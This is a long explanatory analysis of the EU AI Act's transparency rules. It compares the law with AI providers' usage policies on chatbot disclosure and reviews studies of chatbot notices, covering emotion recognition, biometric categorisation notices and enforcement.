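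OpenAI's examples show why such a promise would matter. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. OpenAI also describes a dot that starts a refund request with a shop after the user agrees. In both cases, whether a notice is needed depends on how carefully the user reads the message and on who deals with the reply. Reynar quotes OpenAI as calling a dot "an extension of you", but the Guidelines require an agent to present itself as artificial and acting for somebody else.

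Meta has also tested the reverse, using human contractors to place some of the calls that users requested through Muse, according to internal posts seen by Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). A restaurant that gets such a call is talking to a human, so Article 50(1) requires no AI notice, even if software wrote the caller's script. An automatic announcement that "an AI is calling" would be false. The user may believe that only a machine has seen the booking details. Article 50 does not require Meta to correct that belief, though data protection law may require it to tell users who receives their data.

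## How companies have put the chatbot notice into practice

The chatbot on a shop's website often runs on a language model from another company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Article 50(1) does not require a company that supplies only the model to give an AI notice, but Anthropic requires businesses that build consumer chatbots on its models to give one. OpenAI used to have a similar rule but no longer does.

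These companies also run their own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and are the providers of those chatbots. Gausen and colleagues noted that at least two well-known chatbots carried AI labels before the law required them.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its *Usage Policy* (2024) into effect on 6 June 2024, eight weeks before the AI Act entered into force. The policy required all customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they were AI systems. The same rule applied to interactive AI agents and to products that let minors use the models directly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, a summary for customers, listed the disclosure requirements as new.

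The rule is therefore two years older than the legal duty. The Act may still have influenced it, since the EU had by then been working on the law for three years and Anthropic had just opened its own chatbot to EU users.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* is more specific than the earlier version. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party analysis. Businesses must now give the notice at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. They don't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model, so a hotel's chatbot could open with "Hi, I'm the hotel's AI assistant."

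Anthropic's rule is stricter than Article 50(1) in two ways. It makes no exception for chatbots that are obviously AI. It also requires a business to either repeat the notice in every session or show it in the interface, while the European Commission left unclear what to do about returning users.

Anthropic's policy does not specify how prominent a notice in the interface must be, so a business that puts the notice in tiny grey letters might comply with the policy but still break the EU AI Act.

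Anthropic has also replaced "customer-facing" with "consumer-facing" in its rule. If a wholesaler runs a chatbot that only professional builders can use, the builders are customers but not consumers, so it is less certain that the current rule covers the chatbot. The Act protects professionals too. Anthropic had already set a similar limit in its *Usage policy update* (2025), where it said that its extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as legal and financial ones, did not apply to dealings between businesses.

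Anthropic also prohibits customers from using fake personas to convince people they are talking to a human, except in clearly disclosed fiction. This matters most for AI companions. An app built on Claude may offer a character with a name and a life story, but it must tell the user that the character is an AI.

A separate Anthropic rule covers people who may never talk to the AI. If an insurer uses Claude to recommend whether to pay a claim, the insurer must tell the customer that AI helped produce the decision, even if an employee delivers it. This is closer to the Act's duty to inform people about high-risk systems than to the chatbot notice. A chatbot that gives personal medical or tax advice would need both disclosures, and Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review such advice before the user receives it.

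### OpenAI's former rule

A 2023 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* contains a rule, much like Anthropic's, that chatbots and other automated systems had to tell users they were interacting with an AI. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law also had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limitations.

OpenAI has since dropped the general rule for chatbots. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but do not require businesses to say that a chatbot is an AI. None of the entries in the policy's list of past revisions mentions the change.

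OpenAI did not revise its *Usage policies* (2025) when Article 50 began to apply. The policies took effect on 29 October 2025 and remained in force throughout summer 2026. OpenAI announced the next revision on 21 October 2026. According to OpenAI's summary, the changes concerned the training of other models, the protection of young people, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access to its models.

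OpenAI's ban on deceit is weaker than the duty to disclose in Article 50(1). If a dentist's booking bot introduces itself as Anna and says that she is sitting at the front desk, that is a lie and breaks OpenAI's policy. If the bot only writes "Hi, this is Anna, when would you like to come in?", many patients will still think Anna is a person, but it is much less clear that the dentist has deceived them. Article 50(1) requires a notice in both cases.

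OpenAI is stricter about professional titles and bars businesses from stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials. The neurosurgeon persona that Diep tested would probably break this policy, even with an AI label above the chat.

Some of OpenAI's other terms require honesty about AI in narrower situations. Its *Europe Terms of Use* forbid individual users to present output as human-made when it was not. Businesses that build chatbots have separate terms.

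OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require disclosure only for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their own users to do the same. An insurer whose phone bot uses such a voice must tell callers under its contract with OpenAI, but the contract has no equivalent rule for the insurer's written chatbot.

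The following table compares the main rules with Article 50(1).

| Rule | Who must act | Which systems | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | The provider of the system | Interactive AI systems, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Businesses using its models | Chatbots and other automated systems | Not specified |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Businesses using its models | Customer-facing chatbots and agents, and products for minors | Not specified |
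| Anthropic, November 2026 | Businesses using its models | Consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that deal directly with external users | At the start of each session, or in the interface |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Customers using Prompt-to-Voice | Speech made with that tool | Not specified |

### Watermarks are not notices

OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, has sections on banned practices, training data and the origin of AI-generated content, but none on telling people that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI says on the page that customers are responsible for working out and meeting their legal obligations.

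The section on content describes hidden watermarks in images and audio, and a public tool for detecting them. Both help with the marking duty in Article 50(2) but not with the AI notice, because a caller cannot hear a watermark in the voice of the insurer's phone bot.

A company's signature on the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is not evidence that its chatbots tell users they are AI.

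### What a contract can add to the law

Contracts can help where Article 50(1) leaves unclear who is at fault, as when a shop deletes a vendor's label. Anthropic's policy applies to businesses that build on Claude, those that access it through cloud companies, and users of the resulting products, so the shop would probably break the policy by deleting the label, whether or not it is a provider under the Act. Anthropic can warn the shop, or limit or end its access.

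That protection depends on Anthropic finding out that the label has been deleted. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models, but a label on a website does not have to pass through the model. The model may give the same answers with or without the label, so Anthropic could easily miss the deletion unless someone reported it. The shop's visitors are not parties to the contract and would have to complain to Anthropic or a public authority.

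The policy's wording also fits some AI agents badly. It requires agents to tell "users" that they are AI, but a landlord who receives an email from a tenant's AI agent may not be a user.

Another limit of contracts is that they may not cover every chatbot built on a company's models. The *Usage Policy* (2025) of the French company Mistral AI covers Le Chat, the company's own chatbot, and the platform on which businesses use its models. Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms*, customers who use its products on its infrastructure must follow that policy. The policy does not cover Mistral's open-source models, or products that customers run on their own or a partner's servers. A business that downloads an open-source model and builds a chatbot on it is therefore outside the policy, although Article 50(1) still applies to the chatbot.

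For products that partners host, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers to disclose AI-generated audio wherever the law requires it. A customer who breaks the law on this point therefore also breaks its contract with Mistral, but the terms create no new duty to inform callers.

### Twelve chatbots on Finnish health websites

*Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites* (Vesala, Rauti and colleagues, 2026) looks at what people see when they open a chat window on the websites of Finland's wellbeing services counties, the regional authorities that run health and social care. The researchers, from the University of Turku, went through the websites of 21 counties and chose 12 that had working chatbots.

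The researchers put the same scripted questions to each chatbot in English and Finnish. One script described a common cold and the other chest pain, and both included a question about whether to ignore the symptom. The researchers noted whether the chatbot said it was an AI, looked for its supplier's name, and recorded what data the website sent to other companies.

Only one of the 12 chatbots told users about the AI before the conversation began.

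| Supplier | Number of chatbots | What they appeared to be | AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telia Ace | 3 | Rule-based | None |
| VideoVisit | 2 | Rule-based | None |
| Boost.ai | 1 | Generative AI | None |
| Unknown | 5 | Rule-based | None |
| Unknown | 1 | Generative AI | A greeting that called it an "AI-powered" bot |

Vesala and colleagues conclude that the counties' chatbots did not yet meet the requirements of Article 50(1), but their evidence does not fully support this. Ten of the chatbots seemed to offer fixed options or react to keywords, and the European Commission says that such simple bots need no notice. The researchers say they could not determine whether the chatbots were AI systems under the Act. Some suppliers advertised AI features that the tests did not reveal.

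Of the two chatbots that evidently used generative AI, one gave a notice and the other did not. In total, 11 of the 12 chatbots gave no notice, but it is unclear whether all of them were AI systems, so the study cannot show how many needed one.

The researchers were unsure whether even the one greeting was good enough. It would probably pass under the Guidelines, which came out after the study, because the Commission suggests "This is an AI-powered assistant" as a spoken notice.

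Another chatbot displayed a warning that it might make mistakes and was not meant to recommend treatment. This made it clear that users were dealing with a bot, but not whether the bot used AI. If it did, it would be hard to say whether the warning satisfied the rule. The Commission wants people to learn that they are dealing with something artificial and non-human, and "bot" conveys that to anyone who knows the word, but some older patients may not.

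None of the counties could easily have argued that it was obvious people were talking to an AI. Vesala and colleagues point out that a chat window on a public website may also connect people to staff. They sometimes found it hard to tell whether a human or a machine was answering, even though they were visiting the websites to study chatbots.

The missing notice matters more when the answers are unreliable. In the first test, the Boost.ai chatbot recognised the mild illness only in Finnish and the serious one only in English. A patient who thought a nurse was answering might have had less reason to doubt the reply.

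The researchers presented the study in April 2026, before Article 50 applied, so the missing notices did not break the Act at the time. They do not give the date of the tests, and the counties may have added notices since. They also could not see whether a county had customised its chatbot, so the supplier of the Boost.ai chatbot may never have built in a notice, or the county may have removed one. Vesala and colleagues suggest that suppliers either build the notice into the chatbot or require the county by contract to display it.

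### What the Finnish websites did with data

An AI notice would not have told patients that most of the websites sent their data to outside companies. Seven of the 12 sent the words that visitors typed into the search box, and nine sent the addresses of the pages they visited. Two sent neither. The recipients included Meta (four websites) and Google (three).

The researchers found no sign that the chatbots themselves passed conversations to outside companies. But the chatbots often answered with a link to another page of the website, and following the link could expose the patient to tracking. A patient who asked about a sensitive illness might open a page whose address revealed the subject.

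The websites' privacy policies did not mention the chatbots or the use of AI, and did not properly explain the data transfers to outside companies. Vesala and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. A county could therefore breach the GDPR even if its AI notice fully met Article 50. Unlike Article 50, the GDPR already applied when they ran the tests.

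### An audit that took two hours

*Engaged AI Governance* describes a startup that decided its chatbot already met Article 50(1). The startup makes software for training and guiding industrial workers, and has about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the Act for the study, and ranked possible measures by their likely benefit and effort.

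The chatbot notice was a "quick win", as expected. Checking the chatbot and recording the result took about two hours, while setting up a system to log what the AI did took about 32 working hours.

The developers also gave high ratings to measures that helped users, including the AI notice, and low ratings to paperwork they thought mainly served auditors and regulators. This is some reason to expect little resistance to the notice inside companies. Still, seven of the eight agreed that AI rules in general competed with product improvements for time and money.

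The study covered one small company, and one of the study's two authors was the company's AI governance officer, who had a professional interest in the project's success. The other author had no ties to the company, and an outside researcher helped run the workshop.

The audit also took place months before the European Commission published its Guidelines, and its conclusion is now less certain. The Commission asks for an explicit sentence such as "You are chatting with an AI", and none of the three disclosures the audit relied on (the chatbot's name, an icon and an opening message) contains one.

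The company might still be able to use the exception for obvious cases. Its users are probably mostly workers who open the chatbot inside a professional tool, and trained staff are one of the Commission's examples. If the company did not want to rely on the exception, it could add one sentence to the opening message. It would also need to check whether a screen reader can read the notice aloud. The workshop had listed accessibility as a task, but the published account of the audit reports no such test.

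### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Many developers publish their work on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, datasets and small applications called Spaces, which can be chatbots. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for references to the Act in all public projects created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after Article 50 began to apply. It searched their description pages, discussions and records of changes.

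Of more than 4.2 million description pages, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Mentions were even rarer among Spaces, where a chatbot notice would matter most. There, 171 of about 1.45 million pages mentioned the Act. Of those, 57 made a statement about compliance or responsibility, and the rest offered tools for checking compliance or information about the law.

The researchers counted explicit mentions of the Act, so these figures do not show how many chatbots lack a notice. The count would miss a Space that displays "You are chatting with an AI" if its description page never named the law, and would include a project that claimed to comply even if its chatbot posed as a human. Many Spaces are not chatbots, and developers who try out a demonstration on an AI website may find it obvious that they are using AI.

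Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that the gap between published projects and documented compliance requires immediate action. Their argument is more convincing for general-purpose models, whose makers must publish certain documents, than for chatbots, because Article 50(1) requires the provider to inform the person in the conversation, which a statement on a description page would not usually do.

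The statements that did exist were mostly short and tended to cover who was responsible for compliance rather than how it had been achieved. In some, developers claimed that their own project complied, while in others they passed the responsibility to users. Such a statement does not change who is the provider of a chatbot under the Act, so a developer who publishes a finished chatbot commercially cannot transfer the duty to its users by writing that they must follow EU law.

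Complaints from other users did little to make up for this. The researchers found 15 discussions that alleged violations of the Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of those. Of the other five, four were about licences and copyright and one was about the ethics of a model. None of those five was about a chatbot that failed to disclose it was AI.

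Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face check projects automatically and prompt developers to add missing compliance information. For chatbots, the check would have to open the application and look at the first screen, because a description page can contain all the compliance information while the chat window labels the chatbot "Anna from support".

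## Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The exposure notice in Article 50(3) is for people whom an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system analyses. Unlike the people covered by the AI notice, who interact with a machine, they may have no other contact with the system. According to the European Commission, these systems increasingly analyse people without their knowledge.

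Three definitions in Article 3 of the Act determine whether a system needs the notice. For details, the European Commission's Guidelines on Article 50 refer readers to its guidance on high-risk AI. The relevant part of that guidance is the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) (the high-risk draft), published in May. The final Guidelines on Article 50, published in July, therefore relied partly on a draft.

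### What counts as biometric data

Under Article 3(34), biometric data are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. These characteristics include the face, fingerprints, heartbeat, gait and typing rhythm. The European Commission points out in the high-risk draft that this definition is broader than the one in EU data protection law, which covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A camera that estimates visitors' ages can therefore process biometric data under the AI Act even if it cannot identify them.

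Information about clothes and possessions is not biometric data. Software that follows a man through a station by his red scarf therefore uses none, and neither does a supermarket system that only recognises when a product goes into a bag.

Because biometric data must be "personal" data, sellers of anonymous analytics could argue that their products don't process any. For example, a shop-window camera might turn a face into the label "woman, 30 to 40" and delete the image a fraction of a second later. The seller could say that the label doesn't relate to an identifiable person. This defence is risky because the Commission's examples include vending machines that estimate a buyer's age from the face, and call-centre software whether or not it is meant to identify the caller.

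### Emotions and intentions, but not tiredness

Under Article 3(39), an emotion recognition system is one whose purpose is to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data. Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and amusement. The European Commission treats the list as open and reads the term broadly, so a company can't avoid the rule by saying its software detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

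The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The following pairs from the high-risk draft show how small the difference can be.

| Emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Software that infers emotions from the way someone types | Software that infers emotions from the typed words | Typing rhythm is biometric data, but text is not |
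| A game that measures players' amusement from their faces | A broadcaster's tool that counts how often newsreaders smile | The tool draws no conclusion about how the newsreaders feel |
| A smartwatch that infers sadness from voice or heart rate | A car camera that notices a driver falling asleep | Sleepiness is a physical state |

The definition includes intentions, so it can cover some anti-theft software in shops. Software that recognises a bottle going into a coat pocket detects only an object, but software that predicts from a customer's gait and gestures that he is about to steal infers an intention from biometric data. The European Commission gives a similar example of police body cameras that assess from posture, movement and face whether someone is likely to start a fight.

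A system that detects a physical state rather than an emotion may still need a notice as a biometric categorisation system. For example, the Commission classes software that analyses patients' gait and sorts them by stage of disease as biometric categorisation.

### Typed chats, transcripts and voices

A furniture shop might use software that flags support chat messages such as "this is the third time I've asked" and passes the customer to a senior employee. The software infers anger only from text, so the shop does not have to give customers the emotion recognition notice.

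If a shop's telephone line uses software to infer emotions from tone, pitch and volume, the shop must tell callers. According to the European Commission, this applies whether the shop uses the software to transfer angry callers to an employee or only to compile satisfaction statistics.

In a third design, the shop turns each call into a transcript and analyses only the words. The transcription software processes the caller's voice, but the conclusion about her mood comes from the text, so this is probably not emotion recognition under the definition's wording. That would change if the transcript included labels such as "shouting" and the software used them to infer anger, because the inference would then rely on how the caller sounded.

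One can object to treating text differently from biometric signals, since an angry letter often reveals more than an angry voice. A possible defence is that people choose their words but have less control over their pitch or pulse. Still, whether the notice is required depends on how software infers a mood, and customers whose moods are inferred from their messages may feel just as exposed.

### A voice chatbot that infers the caller's mood

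If a bank's voice bot answers questions and also infers whether callers are upset, its provider must ensure callers are told they are talking to an AI, and the bank must tell them that emotion recognition is in use. One greeting can cover both: "You are speaking to an AI assistant, not a person. It also analyses your voice for signs of emotion."

It is harder to decide when a voice bot has the "purpose" of recognising emotions. A companion app marketed as able to hear how its users feel clearly has that purpose, while a bot that converts speech into text and responds only to the words does not. The unclear cases are bots that process sound directly and answer more gently when someone is crying, although their makers never planned or advertised this. The European Commission says that AI companions might in certain cases be intended for emotion recognition, for example through voice or video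 calls. It therefore considers what the provider intended, and a gentle answer alone probably does not show that intention. Instructions to detect distress from the voice would be much stronger evidence.

The Commission expects companion apps to repeat the AI notice in riskier situations, such as when a user is in emotional distress. An app that detects distress from the user's words does not become an emotion recognition system. If it detects distress from a trembling voice, it does, so users must also be told that the system is in use, and the app falls into the high-risk class.

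### Sorting people by age, gender or other traits

Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. The possible categories listed in Recital 16 include sex, age, hair colour, tattoos, personality traits, language and religion. Biometric categorisation is a different task from identifying people or verifying their identity.

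Online age checks can involve either biometric categorisation or identity verification. A betting site uses biometric categorisation if it estimates from a selfie whether a visitor is over 18. It verifies the visitor's identity if it instead reads the date of birth on an identity card and compares the card's photograph with a selfie. A site that offers both methods needs to give the exposure notice only to visitors who choose the estimate.

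These visitors will usually realise that software is examining their faces, because they have just taken the picture for that purpose. The site must still tell them, because paragraph 3 has no exception for obvious cases. A sentence above the camera button is enough. The notice is more informative when a site estimates age from typing patterns, another method the European Commission mentions, because people don't generally expect their typing to reveal their age.

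An advertising screen that guesses whether a passer-by is a man or a woman, and advertises razors or lipstick accordingly, is also a biometric categorisation system. The high-risk draft gives a similar online example of a website that infers customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising. A screen that only counts the people in front of it is not a biometric categorisation system, because it doesn't assign them to categories. If it also judges whether they enjoy the advertisement, it becomes an emotion recognition system.

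### The exception for try-on filters

The definition excludes categorisation that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". According to Recital 16, the categorisation feature must be unusable without the main service and must not be a means of avoiding the Act's rules.

The recital gives two examples of filters that "could" qualify. One lets shoppers on an online marketplace preview a product on themselves, and the other lets users of a social network change their pictures or videos. In the first case, a spectacles shop might sort faces by width and shape to place the frames correctly, and this sorting has no use apart from the preview.

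The spectacles shop would probably lose the exception if it kept the results and used them to show anti-wrinkle cream to customers whose faces looked older, because the preview works without that use of the data. A betting site would also struggle to call its age estimate ancillary. The law may require the site to check ages, but that is a legal reason rather than a technical one, and the site could use identity cards instead. The advertising screen does not need to guess anyone's gender to show advertisements.

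The exception for ancillary features applies only to biometric categorisation. A social network therefore cannot use it for a filter that draws a rain cloud over anyone the filter judges to be sad. The network could avoid the notice if the cloud appeared whenever the corners of a mouth turned down, because the filter would then detect an expression without inferring an emotion.

### Who must give the notice, and to whom

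The duty to give notice falls on the deployer, who is often easy to identify. The European Commission looks at who decides whether, why and how to use the system, and that person need not control the technology. A shop that installs age-estimating cameras is the deployer even if a security contractor operates them.

An advertising screen may involve a shopping centre that rents out the space, a company that runs the screen and a cosmetics brand that pays for the advertisement. If the screen company decides to analyse faces, it is the deployer. A brand that only buys a slot is not a deployer, by analogy with how the Commission treats companies that commission advertisements. The shopping centre could also be a deployer if it helped decide how the cameras work.

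The rule is less clear for devices used at home. Someone who wears a mood-tracking watch for personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act, so the wearer doesn't have to notify anyone. The watch's maker is its provider, and paragraph 3 places no duty on providers. But the maker may also be a deployer if it runs the analysis for its own purposes, such as studying customers' moods. The Commission seems to take that view of game makers, because one of its examples is a message to players before a computer game starts.

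The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. In a shop, this means anyone the camera analyses, whether or not they buy anything. If a game for eight-year-olds reads players' faces, its maker could write, "The camera watches your face to guess how you feel." Telling only the parent who bought the game would not be enough.

### What the notice must say

The deployer must tell people that the system is operating, but need not explain why. According to the European Commission, the deployer also need not mention other purposes for which the system processes information.

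The Commission gives two examples of such notices. One is a centrally placed pop-up, shown before a computer game starts, which tells players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The other is a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room, which tells visitors that cameras capture their faces to assign them to an age group. Neither notice explains what the company wants the results for.

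The next table applies the same approach to possible signs for the exhibition. The Commission has not assessed these wordings, but the general rule that a notice must be clear and distinguishable is a fairly good guide to which would pass.

| Sign | Likely to be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "CCTV in operation" | No | Visitors learn about the camera but not about the sorting |
| "We use AI to improve your visit" | No | It could refer to an audio guide or ticket sales |
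| "Biometric categorisation system in use" | Doubtful | It is accurate, but many visitors will not know the term |
| "AI cameras here estimate your age group from your face" | Yes | Visitors learn what is operating and what it does to them |

Deployers can also use icons or speech, or combine several forms of notice. The Commission tells them to consider the place, the people, how long those people are exposed to the system, and whether the deployer already has a way to contact them. A gym that analyses members' faces at every visit could write to them in advance and put up a sign. A railway station has no list of passengers to write to, so it would depend on signs or announcements.

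The notice must come no later than the first exposure, so its position can matter as much as its wording. A small sign on the advertising screen comes too late if the camera analyses passers-by before they are close enough to read it. An exhibition room has entrances where everyone must pass a sign, but people can approach a screen on a public square from all sides. The screen's operator could shorten the camera's range or put signs further out.

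### Recordings that someone analyses later

The European Commission applies the notice requirement both to live systems and to analysis done later. Otherwise a shop could avoid telling its customers by recording them first and analysing their faces afterwards.

The deadline for old recordings is less clear. Suppose a museum films visitors in May for security and decides in October to estimate their ages from the footage. If "exposure" means being filmed, the deadline passed in May, before the museum decided to do the analysis. If it means the analysis, the museum still has time to give notice but has no way to reach most of the visitors. On either reading, it would be safer to put up a sign and analyse only footage recorded afterwards.

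A call centre can give notice more easily, because it usually has its customers' addresses and can write to them before it analyses their recorded voices. The Commission also allows notice in advance, so a suitable greeting would be, "We record this call and may later use software to analyse your voice for signs of emotion." The usual phrase, "We may record calls for training purposes," does not mention the analysis.

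### Uses that a notice cannot make lawful

Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, and biometric categorisation that deduces certain protected characteristics, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law.

The ban on emotion recognition at work complicates the call-centre example. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines on the bans list voice recognition that tracks call-centre employees' anger as a prohibited use. Because a call includes both voices, a company that wants to know whether its customers are angry must make sure that the software does not also assess its employees. If it assesses both, the ban applies even if the company notifies the staff. The ban's exception for medical and safety reasons does not cover checks on whether employees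 are polite.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use biometric data to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the Commission's guidelines, mentions software that guesses social media users' political orientation from their photographs and sends them matching political messages. The ban also covers an advertising screen that guesses passers-by's sexual orientation, even if a sign tells them so, but not one that guesses only their gender.

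The ban in Article 5(1)(g) does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, even when this involves such traits. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission gives the example of sorting medical images by skin or eye colour to make diagnoses more accurate. Developers can also use this exception to check that their data represent different groups of people.

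### What the notice adds before December 2027

Systems that are not banned may still be high-risk, but the postponed high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

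Until December 2027, the exposure notice is the Act's main protection for people analysed by a lawful emotion recognition system. It informs them that the system is in use, but not whether it works. The European Commission acknowledges "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Paragraph 3 does not require an insurer whose software classifies a caller as angry to tell the caller about these concerns.

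The high-risk rules may never apply to age and gender estimation. Biometric categorisation is high-risk as a biometric system only when it sorts people by sensitive characteristics, which, once the banned uses are excluded, are mainly ethnic origin, genetic data and health. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an overview by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also places age or gender classification for advertising outside the high-risk class. The duty to notify people exposed to the system still applies, because the European Commission extends it to every biometric categorisation system that the Act does not ban.

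| System | Exposure notice now | High-risk as a biometric system from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software that infers customers' anger from their voices | Yes | Yes |
| Gait analysis that sorts patients by stage of disease | Yes | Yes |
| Facial age estimation on a betting site | Yes | No |
| Advertising screen that guesses gender | Yes | No |
| Mood analysis of typed chats | No | No |
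| Try-on filter that only serves the preview | No | No |

The Commission's two sets of guidance differ slightly on emotion recognition. The Guidelines on Article 50 treat all such systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them. The draft guidance on high-risk systems leaves room for the exemptions in Article 6(3), which cover systems that perform only minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human decision. Few emotion recognition systems are likely to qualify, because the exemptions never apply to profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal traits or behaviour. People exposed to a system that did qualify would still have to be notified.

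### What data protection law adds

The exposure notice can be a single sentence, but the GDPR normally requires a company that processes personal data to tell people who it is, why and on what legal basis it processes the data, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights people have. The European Commission suggests that deployers can sometimes include the exposure notice with this information.

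Combining the two notices is sensible if the exposure notice stays visible. A shop could write on its door, "AI cameras estimate your age group from your face to plan our product range," followed by its name and a link to the full privacy information. It should not put the statement about the cameras behind the link, because customers would walk past the camera before learning about it.

The GDPR also requires a legal basis for the processing, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Putting up a sign does not provide a legal basis, and a customer who walks past one into a shop has not consented to having her face analysed.

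The GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data cover biometric data only when it is used to identify someone uniquely. An advertising screen that guesses viewers' gender and does not store their faces may therefore fall outside those rules. Even then, it is a biometric categorisation system under the AI Act, so its operator must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

### A looser exception for the police

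Paragraph 3 exempts systems that the law "permits" for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The exception for chatbots requires the law to "authorise" the system. According to the European Commission, this means the police need a law that clearly specifies the purposes and circumstances of use before they can use an undercover chatbot. It considers it enough for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation that the rules on police powers permit the use.

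For example, witnesses might describe a suspect with dark hair and brown eyes, and investigators might use AI to filter footage from the crime scene for people who match. The Commission says in the high-risk draft that this may be biometric categorisation. If their general powers permit this filtering, the investigators do not have to inform everyone in the footage, even if no law mentions this kind of AI.

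The Commission's explanation refers to rules that allow the authorities to use such systems "without informing the persons concerned". This could mean that the rules must permit use without notice, or only that they must permit the system, in which case the authorities do not have to inform people. The wording of paragraph 3 favours the second reading, because its test is whether the law permits the system.

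The wording of the exceptions differs in two other ways. The chatbot exception covers the prosecution of crimes, which paragraph 3 does not mention. It also excludes systems that the public use to report crimes, while the exception in paragraph 3 does not. Police who analyse the voices of people calling a crime hotline may therefore not have to disclose the analysis where the law permits it, but a voice bot answering the same calls must still say that it is an AI.

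Private companies will find it difficult to use this exception. The Commission ties it to the powers of law enforcement authorities, so a supermarket that predicts theft from customers' movements should put up a sign. The same applies to a concert organiser whose cameras are used to detect aggression in the crowd. Announcing the system doesn't make it useless, because security staff can still respond when it detects aggression.

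### What companies have done so far

Since the deadline, the law firm McCann FitzGerald has advised organisations to audit the AI they use and to introduce or update notices for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The advice appears in *AI Transparency*, its briefing on deployers' duties, which does not show how many clients followed it. The Commission's game and exhibition are invented examples, so they are not evidence of company practice either.

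Neither source shows what shops, age-check services, call centres, game makers or advertisers have done since August 2026. Neither the advice nor the lack of figures is evidence of widespread compliance or widespread breaches.

Outsiders will also find this duty harder to check than the chatbot rule. Vesala and colleagues could open the chat windows on Finnish health websites and read the first message. A researcher who finds no sign in a shop cannot tell whether the shop is using an age-estimating camera without disclosing it or has only an ordinary camera. Similarly, a company that gives no notice at the start of a phone call may not be analysing anyone's voice.

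Some sectors would be easier to study than others. Researchers could record the wording that visitors see when an age check asks for a selfie, and compare a game's opening messages with its privacy policy. For shops, call centres and advertising screens, they would need the companies or their suppliers to tell them which software is running.

### No right to refuse

Article 50(3) entitles people to know about the system but gives them no right to refuse it. A customer who reads the sign about a shop's camera can shop elsewhere, but a commuter may have only one station, and someone whose house has flooded must call their own insurer. The objection is that these people learn of an intrusion but still have to accept it.

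The best reply is that paragraph 3 is meant to inform people, while other rules decide whether the intrusion is lawful. The bans rule out some uses whatever people are told, and the GDPR gives people rights against other uses. If a company relies on consent, people can refuse or withdraw it. If it relies on its legitimate interests, they can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. People can use these rights only if they know about the system.

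This reply works better for the insurer's caller than for the passer-by, because the insurer knows who is calling and can record an objection. The operator of an advertising screen does not know who is passing, and may have deleted the image before anyone can object. The minimum notice also leaves out the system's purpose and whom to contact, so people depend on the company to follow the GDPR as well.

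The objection is therefore correct about paragraph 3 on its own, and the rest of the law only partly answers it. Deployers could close much of the gap voluntarily. The insurer could let callers press a key to continue without voice analysis, and the betting site could offer an identity check to anyone who does not want their face analysed.

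## Who enforces the rules and what a breach can cost

People who should have received an AI notice or an exposure notice but did not can complain to a public authority. The responsible authority depends mainly on who made the system and who uses it.

### Three kinds of supervisor

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of Article 50, according to the European Commission. The AI Office supervises a smaller group of systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU institutions' own systems. If the European Parliament put an unlabelled chatbot on its website, the Data Protection Supervisor would deal with it.

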